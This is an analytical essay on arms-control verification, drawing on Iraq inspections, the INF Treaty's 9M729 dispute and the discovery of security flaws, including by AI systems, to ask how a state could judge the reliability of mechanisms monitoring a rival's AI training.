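After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 km. The Council kept economic sanctions in place to enforce the order. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while an Action Team from the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Both teams could search anywhere without notice, and the United States lent them a U-2 spy plane.

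Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, inspectors found documents about the bomb programme and refused to hand them over, so Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

The inspectors still achieved a great deal. The Action Team had Iraq blow up the buildings at Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to develop nuclear weapons, and wreck its main enrichment plants. The last highly enriched uranium left the country in February 1994. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

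Iraq's biological weapons were much harder to find because a laboratory can grow bacteria in ordinary equipment. UNSCOM uncovered what Iraq had left out of its declarations by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to the country. Their records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme in July 1995, and UNSCOM had the programme's main production plant demolished the following year.

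Iraq had also destroyed many weapons secretly in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so the totals never matched. South Africa too had dismantled its weapons before inspectors came, but it could show them operating records and had no wish to obstruct them. Iraq had lied so often that few governments believed it when it told the truth. After General Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, the Iraqi government admitted to the crash programme. As Hymans writes, many observers concluded from this that Iraq must be hiding even bigger secrets, although Kamel confirmed that nuclear work had stopped at the end of the war.

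UNSCOM and the United States caused some of the trouble. Hymans, reviewing Gudrun Harrer's study of the Action Team's daily reports, says that UNSCOM sent the team on pointless searches based on poor intelligence and that critics then called the team soft when it found nothing. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, told Harrer that Washington had prolonged the nuclear inspections to justify keeping sanctions. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, so Iraq's complaints about spying had some basis.

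UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

### The inspectors of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The British government published similar claims. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November. UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), handled everything except the nuclear work. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC.

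By March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq, 88 of them new to inspectors. It found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, but it found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than 150 km and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The IAEA examined two important pieces of evidence for a revived nuclear programme. It concluded that certain aluminium tubes were probably meant for artillery rockets, as Iraq said, and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries.

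The United States and Britain invaded anyway. Their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The inspectors were closer to the truth mainly because they could check specific claims on site. The intelligence services had few reliable sources in Iraq after 1998, so they relied on old discrepancies and tips from defectors. They tended to treat missing records as evidence of hidden weapons, and a failure to find anything as evidence of good concealment. Blix also suspected that Iraq still had weapons, but he told the Security Council that "unaccounted for" did not mean that the items existed. The inspectors reported what they had seen and left the rest open. This did not prove that Iraq was disarmed, but it was more accurate than the intelligence services' confident answer.

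### The missile that came after the inspectors

Russia's 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty a year later. Russia denied the charge and said the missile could fly only 480 km, just under the treaty's 500 km limit. A technical analysis in *The Moratorium That Was None* puts its range far beyond that limit.

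According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, and either test could pass as lawful on its own.

The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the right to inspect had lapsed years earlier, in May 2001, while satellite surveillance continued. The INF inspection rules would probably not have exposed this missile even if they had stayed in force. Inspectors measured railcars at the gate of the Votkinsk factory, which made ballistic missiles, and an American team remained there under START I until 2009. But a different company, Novator in Yekaterinburg, developed the 9M729, so inspectors at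 Votkinsk could not have seen it being built.

National technical means detected the violation about five years after the first reported flight tests in 2008. The United States was unwilling to publish this evidence in full, so Russia could keep denying the violation. The two governments discussed the matter in the treaty's commission in November 2016 and December 2017, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports no progress at the first meeting. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia announced in August 2025 that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

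### Five explanations, tested

People who study these regimes offer several reasons for their success. The table shows how far each reason applied.

| | Large, countable objects | Support from national technical means | Access at short notice | Credible penalty | Little to gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Partly: the other side could rearm | Mostly |
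| New START, 2011–2020 | Yes | Strong | Yes | Partly: the other side could rearm | Mostly |
| Declared chemical weapons | Yes | Some | Inspectors stayed on site | Weak | Yes, for old stocks |
| South Africa | No, mostly uranium records | Some | Yes, by invitation | Hardly needed | Yes |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Some | Strong, but often wrong | Yes, with resistance | Severe | No |
| 9M729 | Yes | Strong | No | Weak | No |

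Large objects are easier to inspect, but inspectors also need to see a difference between what the treaty allows and what it forbids. At Votkinsk, there was a physical difference of 20 centimetres. The 9M729 and its launcher were also large, but whether the treaty allowed the missile depended on its range, which inspectors cannot determine by looking at a parked missile. State A would likewise be unable to tell whether a training run was allowed by looking around State B's hall.

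National technical means, such as satellites, supported every arms control regime between Washington and Moscow. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes how the two countries relied on them first and later added data exchanges and inspectors. Satellites and spies can find places missing from a declaration, which inspectors working from a list cannot. Inspectors can in turn correct intelligence services, which were badly wrong about Iraq in 2002, when no inspectors had been on the ground.

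Short-notice access explains much of the difference between inspections in Iraq before and after 1991. Inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START also named the site they wanted to see only after entering the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles out of that site. But such access helps only at places where inspectors have a right to go, as the case of the 9M729 missile shows.

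There is less evidence that penalties made states comply. Under the missile treaties, the main penalty was that the other side could leave and build more weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the American and Russian deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries fully loaded every missile and bomber, so the threat was credible. But leaving a treaty also hurts the country that leaves. When the United States left the INF Treaty, for example, Russia became free to deploy the 9M729 openly. Iraq faced a much harsher penalty, but American officials did not want to lift it even after Iraq had given up its weapons, and a state has little reason to comply if the punishment will continue anyway.

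The last explanation, that the parties had little to gain by cheating, fits most of the successes. The Soviet Union could still reach the targets of its INF missiles with long-range missiles, and a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance under New START. By the 2000s, Russia's leaders were complaining that other countries, such as China, could build the missiles Russia had given up, and Russia went on to develop the 9M729 missile.

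Iraq is the main exception. It wanted to keep its weapons, yet Hymans writes that inspections and sanctions together reduced its nuclear programme to nothing. The inspectors' powers, however, came from Iraq's defeat in a war. State A could not impose such terms on a rival of equal strength, and State B might gain a great deal from a forbidden training run.

A would have to obtain similar powers by agreement, and probably could not get them all at once. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. The two superpowers, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. A first treaty could therefore begin with limited inspections and include a procedure for extending them to new sites and kinds of equipment. The INF Treaty's inspections instead had a fixed end date and stopped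 several years before Russia first flew the 9M729 missile.

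## Working out who would discover a failure, and when

State A stays exposed to a failure for as long as it trusts the broken mechanism, so it needs to know who is likely to notice a failure and how long that would take. Russia had been testing its 9M729 missile for about six years before the United States publicly accused it, a fairly ordinary delay.

### Twelve failures and who exposed them

The start date below for a product flaw is when the flawed version became available. For a deliberate act, it is when the tampering or forbidden work began, or when the ban took effect if that came later.

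| Failure | Began | Became public | Delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, in Intel's SGX | 2015 | August 2018 | 3 years | Academics |
| Downfall, in Intel processors | 2015 | August 2023 | 8 years | An academic |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon security chips | 2010 | September 2024 | 14 years | A security researcher |
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | March 2012 | April 2014 | 2 years | Google and a Finnish security company |
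| Certificate forgery in wolfSSL | August 2017 | April 2026 | Almost 9 years | An AI system at Anthropic |
| Altered constant in Juniper's ScreenOS | 2012 | December 2015 | 3 years | Juniper |
| Dual EC | June 2006 | September 2013 | 7 years | A leaker, Edward Snowden |
| Crypto AG's rigged machines | 1970 | February 2020 | 50 years | Journalists with a leaked CIA history |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Late 1981 | Mid-1991 | Almost 10 years | A defector, and inspectors after a war |
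| Iraq's crash programme | August 1990 | August 1995 | 5 years | A defector, Hussein Kamel |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1992 | 17 years | Defectors, then Russia's president |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2014 | 6 years | American intelligence |

Outsiders found all five accidental flaws. They could buy the chips or download the code and study them without asking anyone. The seven deliberate acts mostly came to light because an insider talked or an intelligence service was watching, and in Iraq's case discovery also depended on the country's defeat in war. Technical experts warned about Dual EC in 2007, but NIST abandoned it only after documents leaked six years later.

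The median delay is 8 years for the accidental flaws and 7 years for the deliberate acts, but the list is too short, and too limited to well-documented cases, for that difference to mean anything. The delays did differ in their consequences. Downfall may have hurt nobody in the eight years before its discovery, because a flaw does no damage until somebody finds and uses it, whereas Iraq's engineers were at work for almost all of the ten years before they were discovered.

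Some people knew about failures long before the public did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments then complained to Moscow in private. Crypto AG's customers had hints too. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, but proof took another 25 years.

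### Why researchers publish, and when

Academics build careers on published results, so a researcher who breaks a famous processor has a strong reason to announce it, and competition adds to the pressure. A group including KU Leuven reported the Foreshadow flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second team independently reported it 20 days later.

Researchers usually don't announce a flaw until the manufacturer has a fix. The public learned of Foreshadow in August 2018, seven months after the first report. Daniel Moghimi told Intel about Downfall in August 2022 and published almost a year later. The delay protects ordinary customers, but if the manufacturer were in state B, A could be the last to learn of the flaw, as with the secret Zcash repair.

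Companies also pay people to report flaws, and Intel has offered up to $100,000 for a serious one in its hardware. Brokers who sell to governments may pay much more for a flaw and for the finder's silence about it. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a hidden way into an Android phone. These prices are for different products, so they don't show how much a forged attestation would sell for, but B could easily outbid Intel if it wanted one badly.

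### Why states keep quiet

An intelligence agency that reports a flaw loses the use of it. According to the Washington Post, the NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw only in early 2017, after somebody stole the agency's tools. Microsoft issued a repair in March. The thieves published EternalBlue in April, and in May criminals or state hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

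American officials have a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to tell its government about newly discovered flaws within 48 hours, often before a repair exists.

Secrets of this kind used to keep well. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret exploits and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile. If B found a flaw in A's monitoring chips on the first day of a five-year treaty, the chance that nobody else would find it before the end would be about

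$$(1-0.057)^5\approx 0.75.$$

If one of State A's own agencies learned how to forge the chip's attestations, it might want to keep the method secret so it could spy on other users of the same chip. A's inspectors would then go on trusting reports that the agency knew could be forged.

Inspectors in Iraq had a similar complaint. Hymans quotes Gudrun Harrer asking why, if American intelligence knew of the suspected laboratories targeted in the December 1998 bombing, it had not told the inspectors so that they could look for themselves. There may have been an innocent reason, such as protecting a source.

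### What insiders risk

A defector risks much more than a researcher does. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995. He went home six months later with a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An employee may be in danger even without knowing about the failure. Iran held Bühler for nine months, although he apparently did not know the machines were rigged.

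The people who do come forward want something in return, such as asylum, money, revenge or a change of government, and this gives some of them a reason to invent information. Their information may still be true, but A should estimate how often insiders give false reports, just as it would estimate the error rate of an instrument.

### Kamel and Curveball

Kamel was an unusually good source because he had run the weapons programmes himself and inspectors could check what he told them. His departure also frightened Iraq into disclosing more. According to Albright, the government immediately handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of a special steel, and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

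Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. He was broadly right about this too, but the claim had little influence. In 2002 American officials cited him as proof of what Iraq had once hidden, but left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. The record of his interview became public only weeks before the invasion. In an October 2002 revision of his study, Albright wrote that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" about steady progress towards a bomb, although the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

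"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence, the BND, that he had worked on trucks fitted out as laboratories for biological weapons. The BND would not let the CIA question him, so American analysts relied on almost 100 second-hand reports. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the story to the United Nations Security Council. He cited three more witnesses, one of whom American intelligence had already marked as a fabricator.

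Three days after Powell's speech, inspectors visited the site where Curveball had said the trucks were and found a wall where he had described an entrance. The invasion went ahead six weeks after the speech. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is al-Janabi, told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

A source can also be right about one period and wrong about another. Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist who described the escorted tours of Tuwaitha, had good knowledge of the 1980s, although Kamel had called him a professional liar. In 2002, eight years after leaving Iraq, Hamza told the US Senate that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005.

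Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B has a hidden data centre. If it exists, suppose the chance that an insider reports it is 30 percent. If it doesn't, suppose there is still a 5 percent chance that somebody invents one. After such a report, A's estimate should rise to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.30}{0.10\times 0.30+0.90\times 0.05}=0.40.$$

That is ample reason to search the place, but a poor one for going to war. If inspectors would find a real data centre four times out of five, finding nothing should bring the estimate back down to about 12 percent. The American and British governments did not make this second adjustment in 2003.

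How inspectors treat people also affects what they learn. According to Hymans's summary, Harrer's study found that the IAEA's team got more and better information from Iraq's scientists by being courteous than UNSCOM did by being aggressive. She relied on the IAEA's own archive, which may be slightly biased in favour of its staff.

### The flaws that AI systems began to find

In 2025 and 2026, a new kind of finder began reporting flaws to OpenSSL, the cryptographic library in which Heartbleed had appeared. This was AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve flaws, one of high severity, one moderate and ten low. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, repeatedly credits AISLE's researchers by name. The claim that an AI system discovered all twelve comes from the company, which Schneier (2026) quotes with approval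 in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. AISLE says three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000 and had gone undetected through more than two decades of audits and millions of hours of automated testing.

OpenSSL announced seven more vulnerabilities on 7 April. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* counts five of them as the company's discoveries. OpenSSL (2026) also credits AISLE on five, but its dates show that other people had reported two of these first. For one of those two, AISLE's report was the sixth in 45 days. An engineer at the software company Red Hat reported the most serious of the seven. AISLE's achievement is still remarkable, but smaller than a count of five out of seven suggests.

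Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was soon searching the same code. OpenSSL (2026) announced another 18 flaws on 9 June, and eight of the credits name Anthropic's staff or a security company working with Claude. Only the credit for the most serious flaw mentions Claude itself, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to finding the other seven. Kovacs (2026) reports in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* that OpenSSL repaired about a dozen more in September. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* reports 16 more repairs in the later version 4.1.1.

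The flaw in wolfSSL would worry A more than most of these. An attacker could forge a certificate for any website, and a device using the library would accept it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* describes wolfSSL as common in small embedded devices, which a treaty's monitoring equipment would probably resemble. B could have used such a forgery to pose as A's server and send a monitoring device false instructions. The flaw was in every release from version 3.12.0, which came out in August 2017.

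The flaw went unreported for almost nine years. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Claude found it on 26 March 2026, and the developers received the report that day. They released a repair 13 days later, and Anthropic published the details on 2 June.

### Who gains from faster discovery

Defenders gain if repairs keep pace with discoveries. AISLE claims that its system wrote the repairs for half of the 20 OpenSSL flaws it found, and that it now checks proposed changes before they reach users. Elsewhere, repairs lag far behind. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had identified 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026.

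| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a fix. The bottleneck is the number of people available to check the findings and fix them. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by a writer from OpenSSL, says that the project received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published flaw. The others also had to be reviewed, and proving that a reported flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a real one.

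Attackers can use the same tools, as Schneier points out, and they can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. AISLE reports that exploits for January's most serious flaw appeared online quickly. Anyone who had not yet installed the repair was then in more danger than before the announcement. This matters for A because a sealed device in B's hall would probably be among the last to get a repair, since it accepts an update only after both governments have signed it.

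A list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. Anthropic holds thousands of them, and B's intelligence service would surely like to read them. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. A treaty could have every laboratory that tested the monitoring equipment do the same, so that both sides could later establish who had known what. Anthropic's dates come from its own records, so the treaty would need an independent party to date each hash. The method would not expose a laboratory that published no hash for a finding.

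States that hoard secret flaws have the most to lose when others find the same ones. AISLE reported one of April's OpenSSL flaws on 6 January, and Anthropic found it independently 63 days later, before OpenSSL had released a fix. Six of June's 18 flaws were each reported by more than one party. If outsiders found half of a state's secret flaws each year instead of 5.7 percent, the chance of a flaw staying secret for five years would fall from 75 percent to 3 percent.

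That may be too hopeful, because flaws that several people find within weeks are probably the easy ones, and an agency would keep the difficult ones. The agency could also turn to products whose code outsiders cannot read, including much of the firmware inside processors. Searching code like OpenSSL's also would not have revealed who owned Crypto AG or what Iraq was building at Tarmiya.

### Who is looking, would they tell, and how soon?

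A should put these questions to anyone who proposes a mechanism, and ask for names and dates in the answers.

Academics studied SGX because they could buy it in a shop. If a factory made a chip only for the treaty, and A and B kept every copy, academics would have none to examine. A could insist that universities in several countries receive spare chips and the firmware's source code. For a hidden data centre, the only people looking may be intelligence services and B's own employees.

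The people who find a failure must also be free to report it. Researchers in B may need their government's permission to publish. A's intelligence agencies may prefer to stay silent, so A's government should decide beforehand that the agencies will report any flaw they find in treaty equipment to its inspectors. Insiders need a private way to reach the inspectors, and they need to know that somebody will get their families out of the country. A should pay insiders only for information that inspectors can check, because paying for alarming stories would attract more fabricators like Curveball.

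OpenSSL took 44 days to announce and repair January's most serious flaw and 43 days for June's, but B needs only 29 days to complete a forbidden run. A should therefore hear of a flaw when the manufacturer does, before a repair exists. B would probably demand the same right, and could then use the flaw until it was repaired. A would need inspectors ready to enter the hall the same week it learned of the flaw.

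## Correcting the record for scrutiny and survivorship

Van Schaik and colleagues list twelve attacks on SGX that required a fix from Intel, while Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. The two records would look different even if the mechanisms were equally reliable, because any university could buy an SGX processor and attack it for years, whereas few people outside governments have ever read an inspector's report. State A therefore can't conclude from this comparison alone that inspectors are more dependable than chips.

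Scrutiny bias arises because systems examined more closely show more failures. Survivorship bias comes from judging a class only by the members that lasted or became known. Both can be corrected for, but only roughly.

### Failures divided by what?

A count of failures means little until A divides it by something. There are four obvious choices.

| Failures per | Can A measure it? | How it can mislead |
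|---|---|---|
| System | Yes, for products on sale and published treaties | One minor flaw and total collapse both make a system "broken" |
| Year in service | Yes | A year in which nobody looked counts as a year of safety |
| Researcher-year | Only indirectly, for example from papers and credited reports | Secret research leaves no papers |
| Inspection | Yes, where governments publish the number | A visit to the wrong building counts as a success |

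Counting failures per system barely distinguishes one TEE from another, since van Schaik and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks on nearly all of them. Counting failures per inspection can mislead. Inspectors made roughly 20 routine visits to Tuwaitha in the 1980s and reported no violation, so Iraq's failure rate per inspection was zero even though its scientists were working on enrichment nearby.

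A would most like to know the number of failures per researcher-year, and OpenSSL shows why. According to Fort, OpenSSL announced four flaws in September 2025, then 12, 7, 18 and 9 in four announcements between January and August 2026. The increase came from more people and AI systems looking, not from the library suddenly getting worse. Schneier quotes AISLE as saying that one of January's flaws was older than OpenSSL itself and was inherited from an earlier library. Flaws found per year rose sharply, but flaws found per hour of searching may have fallen.

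Nobody records the hours of scrutiny, so *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) uses a rough substitute, the number of people who contributed security repairs. At Mozilla and at Tomcat, a web server project, this number rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. This could mean that more effort leads to more repairs, or that a wave of new flaws brings in more people to repair them.

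### What A can infer from silence

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system is broken, and then hears of no break. If *q* is the chance that a break would have become public, A's new estimate is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q)+0.5}.$$

For a popular processor that many universities attack, *q* might be 0.8, and the absence of reported breaks lowers the estimate to about 17 percent. For a classified chip, *q* might be 0.1, and the same absence lowers the estimate only to about 47 percent, so A has learned almost nothing about that chip.

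Classified hardware should have a low *q* because hardly anyone can examine it, and an engineer who finds a flaw will report it to an employer who keeps it secret. Secret inspection regimes have the same problem because inspectors owe their organisation confidentiality and governments often prefer to complain in private, as Britain and the United States did for years about Soviet biological weapons.

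Even a long silence is limited evidence of security. If a flaw had the same 10 percent chance of exposure every year, A would need about 15 quiet years to learn as much as it learns from silence about the popular processor. But the chance falls as quiet years pass, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the secret exploits Ablon and Bogart studied at RAND lasted ten years or more, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. A flaw that has stayed hidden for five years is probably one of the difficult ones, so A learns less from the sixth quiet year than from the first.

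The same exploits provide rare evidence of how many flaws public records miss. Threatpost reports that 40 percent of the roughly 200 flaws were still not public when RAND studied them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample was small and possibly unusual, so the figure cannot be generalized to all software.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish caught the first time. This method, called capture–recapture, can also be used to estimate the number of flaws.

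Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a program, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The smaller team found a quarter of the larger team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, there must be

$$\frac{20\times 15}{5}=60.$$

The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so another 30 remain.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that the number of flaws does not change in the meantime. Real teams tend to use similar methods, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose both use the same testing tool, and the program also contains 40 flaws that this tool cannot detect. The teams could still find 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 in common, and A would still calculate 60, but the true total would be 100. If the teams also started with the same suspicious files and therefore shared 10 flaws instead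 of 5, the estimate would drop to 30. A would then think that only 5 flaws remained to be found.

### A real overlap: CVE-2026-28386

The flaws that OpenSSL announced in April 2026 included CVE-2026-28386, an error in its code for AES, the most widely used standard cipher. On certain processors, the code could read up to 15 bytes past the end of the data it was encrypting or decrypting. The error did not reveal those bytes, but it could crash the program. This was the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic found separately, nine weeks apart.

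The April announcement and OpenSSL's June announcement credit AISLE's researchers with seven flaws and Anthropic's own staff with eight. Only CVE-2026-28386 is credited to both groups, so capture–recapture estimates 7 × 8 ÷ 1 = 56 flaws in all. Two shared flaws would have lowered the estimate to 28, and three would have lowered it to about 19, which is impossible because the two announcements listed 25.

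An estimate that depends so heavily on one flaw is unreliable, and Fort himself concedes that a single shared discovery doesn't support sweeping conclusions. The 56 could be too low or too high. If the two companies use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. But OpenSSL keeps repairing flaws, and Anthropic could not report one that AISLE had already helped to remove, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. OpenSSL's later repairs have brought the total since April to roughly 60, if the published reports do not count any flaw twice, although some of those flaws may have arrived with newer code.

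### How often two people find the same flaw

Larger studies of rediscovery, where someone independently finds a flaw that somebody else has already found, provide more evidence. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws credited to more than one finder. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) did something similar for more than 2,600 flaws in four products and summarised earlier work, including a study of Google's Chrome browser by Matthew Finifter and colleagues.

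| Source of the flaws | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome (Finifter and colleagues) | 4.6% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 14% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, excluding low severity (Herr and colleagues) | 3.5%, or 2 of 57 |
| Secret exploits (RAND) | 5.76% a year, and under 1% in 90 days |

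Most of these figures probably understate how often different people find the same flaw. Once a flaw is public, nobody gains anything by reporting it again, so researchers can count only the repeat discoveries reported before the announcement. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeats came within a month.

Counting reports can also overstate how often flaws are rediscovered. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper included duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated on its own, and removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox. They kept cases in which two separate parties had used the same tool, because an attacker could use it as well. Keeping those cases is right for judging whether one party would find a flaw another already knows about, but wrong for estimating how many flaws remain, because that estimate assumes independent discoveries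 and shared tools violate that assumption.

RAND's figure covers less than A would like. Lawfare notes that the study measured how often a secret flaw became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry that rival agencies will find the flaw and also keep it secret. B's intelligence service would be such a rival, and none of these studies could observe an agency like that.

Independent reporters now find the same OpenSSL flaw much more often than in 2017. In the April and June announcements and in Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, 13 of 34 flaws have more than one independent reporter. Excluding low-severity flaws, as the 2017 study did, the figure is 5 of 10, compared with 2 of 57 before.

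There are two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for A. The flaws within reach of present methods may be running out, so that searchers keep finding the same ones, in which case OpenSSL is becoming safer. Or the searchers may all have begun to use similar AI tools, which find the same flaws and miss the same others. A can't tell which is right, because the credits don't show which tools most of the finders used. An older case suggests caution about the first explanation. Ozment found that the discovery of old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, slowed over the years, but in a larger study he and Stuart Schechter found that the supply ran out more slowly than he had first predicted.

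Rediscovery is still useful for judging individual flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. If six outsiders report the same flaw in A's monitoring equipment within a few weeks, as happened with another of April's OpenSSL flaws, A should assume that B has found it too.

### The failures that dropped out of view

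The correction so far covers only systems that remain on the list. Other systems have left the list or were never on it, and their absence affects each of the three classes differently.

For chips, the main concern is discontinued products. Intel dropped SGX from its new desktop processors in 2021. Researchers lose interest in a product after its maker abandons it, so its list of known flaws stops growing even if many flaws remain. A product that sold badly may disappear before anyone attacks it and leave no record. Vendors prefer to talk about their newest chip, which has few known flaws partly because researchers have had little time to look. Rocket Lake seemed to have avoided SGX's earlier problems until new attacks appeared. A should therefore ask for the history of every TEE the vendor has sold, including withdrawn ones.

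Cryptography looks strong to people who think of AES and forget the ciphers that cryptographers abandoned. AES has survived attacks by many capable people, which is good evidence about AES but poor evidence about a new design that experts like. To judge a new design, A should follow a whole group of candidates from the start, including the ones that fail. In 2020 the US competition for post-quantum cryptography had 15 candidates left. By the end of 2022, cryptographers had broken at least two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers. That is a failure rate of at least 13 percent in about two years, among designs that had already passed two rounds of expert review. A should judge a proof system that depends on a new mathematical problem by the record of those 15 candidates rather than by that of AES.

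Governments tend to sign the treaties they know how to verify, so the treaties that have a record tend to be the ones that were easier to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, mainly because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Baker reports no clear violations of the test bans, which is a real success, but the negotiators had left out the tests that were hardest to verify. Similarly, the American and Russian treaties limited missiles and deployed warheads but never the warheads in storage, which are much harder to count.

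The filter also works on states. Baker notes that four states that either never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or left it built nuclear weapons. The treaty's inspectors have therefore spent most of their time in countries that did not much want a bomb. The filter isn't perfect, since governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union promptly broke it. But that case supports the same point, because it shows what can happen when governments skip the filter.

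Violations that nobody uncovered are missing from the inspection record altogether. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear systems, and the systems detected them all. Suppose there were three. A system that catches only half of all attempts would still catch three out of three with probability

$$0.5^3=0.125,$$

so the record cannot rule out a fairly mediocre system. The count is also partly circular, because an attempt usually becomes known when somebody detects it. It isn't wholly circular, since defectors and changes of government have exposed some old secrets, such as Iraq's crash programme, that inspectors had missed. If the strongest systems had missed many large violations, a few would probably have come out in the same way.

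### "SGX only looks worse because it is studied more"

Defenders of SGX have a reasonable complaint about scrutiny bias. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Researchers have studied SGX more than competing TEEs.
2. More study exposes more flaws.
3. With equal study, competing TEEs would show as many flaws as SGX.
4. Therefore SGX is no worse than its competitors.

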